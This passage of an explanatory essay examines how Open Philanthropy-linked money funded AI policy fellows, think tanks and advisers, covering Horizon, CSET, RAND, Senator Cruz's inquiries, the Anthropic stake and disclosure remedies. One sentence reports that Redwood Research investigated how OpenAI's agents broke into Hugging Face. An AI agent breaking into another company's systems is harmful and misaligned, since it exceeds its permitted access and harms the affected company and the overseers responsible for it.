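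Spokespeople for both organisations told Bordelon that neither screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. The 2022 wording does not quite contradict them, because a programme can invite people with a certain interest without rejecting others. But it shows whom the funder hoped to attract, and a Senate office that looked at Horizon's page in late 2023 would not have learned this. The investigation does not establish whether Horizon dropped the sentence because it had become independent and set its own criteria or because the sentence looked bad in Washington.

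The fellowship is still described differently in different places. The EA movement's opportunities board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", while a notice on a Rutgers University jobs site offers work on "policy challenges" in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. Both descriptions are public and can be accurate, so this looks like ordinary recruitment. But someone who knew Horizon only as a technology programme might well feel misled on finding it listed under catastrophic risks.

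The critics Bordelon interviewed objected more to hidden funding than to a hidden motive. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Open Philanthropy could push Congress towards certain policies without lawmakers knowing about the conflicts of interest. "It's all kind of hidden," he said. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to the funder. By then, people in the network were talking openly about catastrophe. Dewey Murdick of CSET and Jeff Alstott of RAND had testified to a Senate panel on AI's long-term risks the month before.

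The charge grew as others repeated it. Four days after the investigation appeared, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

### Did the money buy influence?

Bordelon documented who paid the fellows and where they worked, but he largely inferred that they were steering legislation. He had photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum with technology executives, and an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks, but he did not identify a provision that any fellow had written to suit the funder. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the network would draw Congress's attention away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

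Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said Horizon's founders had run the fellowship as consultants until they could set up their own organisation. He said that even during that period Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening ...". Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or direct fellows to specific congressional offices. He did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Several offices stressed that senators or senior staff made the decisions, and none of those that replied complained of being misled.

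Tax filings give some information about the funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles them, lists about $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11.8 million | 39% |
| Charities that mainly manage donor-advised funds | $17.7 million | 59% |
| Others | $0.6 million | 2% |

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. Public filings name the charity but not the donor, so they don't show whether most of Horizon's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, employees of AI companies, or people with no connection to either. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no government or corporate funding, but that would not rule out a personal gift from an AI executive.

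The Washington Examiner found some evidence that some Horizon fellows did work that matched the funder's interests. In its profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Horizon credited her with "supporting export controls", and another fellow studied such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. But a source close to Horizon said fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones.

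The most concrete attempt at influence that Bordelon found came from RAND's Alstott, not from a Senate fellow. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final and said the funder's money had no bearing on its recommendations.

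The request for secrecy deserves criticism, because staff who might write the law saw the proposal before the public could. But it does not show that the grant changed Alstott's mind. Donors often choose people who already agree with them, as Open Philanthropy did with Matheny. CSET's spokeswoman told Bordelon that the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research. That can be true even though the funder had a large influence by choosing who would run the centre.

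### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, began investigating staff on loan to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law used for Buchanan's secondment. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* lists letters to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, but by April 2024 the White House reported only 150 new people in AI jobs. Cruz suspected outsiders had done much of the work.

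In a letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz asked for every borrowed worker's title, office, duties and written agreement. He cited Bordelon's investigation and a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy "from the inside". That went beyond his evidence, because Moskovitz was a philanthropist who had invested in an AI company, and the source of a salary does not show whose interests an employee serves. The Commerce Committee had also hosted a Horizon fellow and later hired that person, though Bordelon does not say for which party's staff.

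Cruz had better grounds for his questions than for his conclusion. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, praised the loan programme's flexibility in 2022. But the auditors also found that the federal personnel office lacked complete and accurate data on the programme and did not know how often agencies used it.

### The Anthropic stake

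Open Philanthropy had close ties to the companies that new AI rules would affect. It gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Muehlhauser joined Anthropic's board, and Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee the company. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works there (Fortune, 2025).

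In April 2026, the Washington Examiner linked the investment to Buchanan's work on the chip controls, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. The newspaper reported that some people saw a conflict of interest in White House advisers coming from a think tank whose main donor had invested in Anthropic.

The timing weakens this charge. CSET researchers were already recommending chip controls in 2020, before Anthropic's first funding round, so they cannot have proposed them to protect that investment. Because the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, Moskovitz's money did not pay for Buchanan's work in the White House, though it did pay the first Horizon fellows.

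Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts. The newspaper cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions.

Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go "entirely" back into philanthropy. In 2025 he gave up the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) describes the new owner as a non-profit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. Moskovitz and Tuna had already given away billions, so private profit is an unlikely motive. But rules on such conflicts exist because outsiders cannot inspect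 motives, and for about four years Moskovitz owned part of an AI company while his foundation paid for advice on AI policy.

It is unclear which rules would have made the stake more valuable. Levine argued that regulating the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller ones. Raji expected licensing to entrench the leaders, because few others could meet the requirements. Both effects are possible, since a small company benefits while it is exempt but faces a new barrier when it tries to catch up. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

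The transfer removed Moskovitz's private gain, but the charity that owns the stake will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, as it prepared to go public, and that its co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of two main channels for the new money.

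Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of this funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. Organisations that scrutinise AI companies could therefore come to depend on those companies' success. That is a more serious conflict of interest than Moskovitz's early investment was when CSET received its last grants in 2021.

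### Doom and hostility to China

Jacobin accused effective altruists of stirring up hostility to China, while Bordelon's critics accused them of spreading fear of an AI apocalypse. Critics were still making the accusation about fear in September 2026, when the Fox News article *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported that they saw "a coordinated AI doomerism campaign".

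Both accusations can be true. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone may want as few governments as possible to have it, and may start by trying to keep it from the one they trust least. The Washington Examiner says many effective altruists' support for export controls grew out of their fear of catastrophe. One accusation is also mainly about CSET's chip specialists, while the other is mainly about Horizon's fellows and RAND.

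It is harder to argue that the security language was only a cover for other motives. Former CSET staff helped to design controls that made AI development in China more expensive, which would be a remarkable length to go to for a pretence. If their concern about China was sincere, they did not deceive the officials who heard it. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had always worked both to keep the United States ahead of China and to make AI safe. Someone with both aims can stress whichever one suits the listener, which is a fair complaint about candour but a much milder one than running a disguised campaign.

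### What disclosure could settle

The complaint about concealment is the easiest to answer. A think tank can name its main funders in every report and link to their published reasons for funding it, as CSET could have done from its first day. A congressional office can say publicly who pays its fellows, which would be close to the full disclosure that Skaggs wanted. Muehlhauser set a reasonable example in 2023 when he disclosed his seat on Anthropic's board in the same post as his policy ideas.

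The government could expose influence by publishing a register of borrowed and donor-funded staff, with their employers, their original donors and the subjects they work on. A register that named only Horizon as the funder would omit the people behind the donor-advised funds. Later in 2024, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether groups including Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as foreign agents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Registering as a foreign agent might reveal more about a British group's lobbying, but it is a poor way to learn what an American donor wants. No register would capture the influence that donors gain by choosing whom to fund, and having more donors with different views would do more to limit it.

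Disclosure alone doesn't resolve a conflict of interest, because a funder that publishes its shareholding still has the same incentive. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Applied strictly, his rule would keep many AI fellows from working on AI, and Zwetsloot argued that offices need such expertise partly to avoid being "overpowered by corporate lobbying". A narrower rule could require funders to publish their holdings and keep fellows off legislation that would directly affect companies in which the funders hold shares. That rule would have kept Horizon's fellows out of the licensing debate in 2023, and it would still do so now if the charity that holds the Anthropic stake were paying them.
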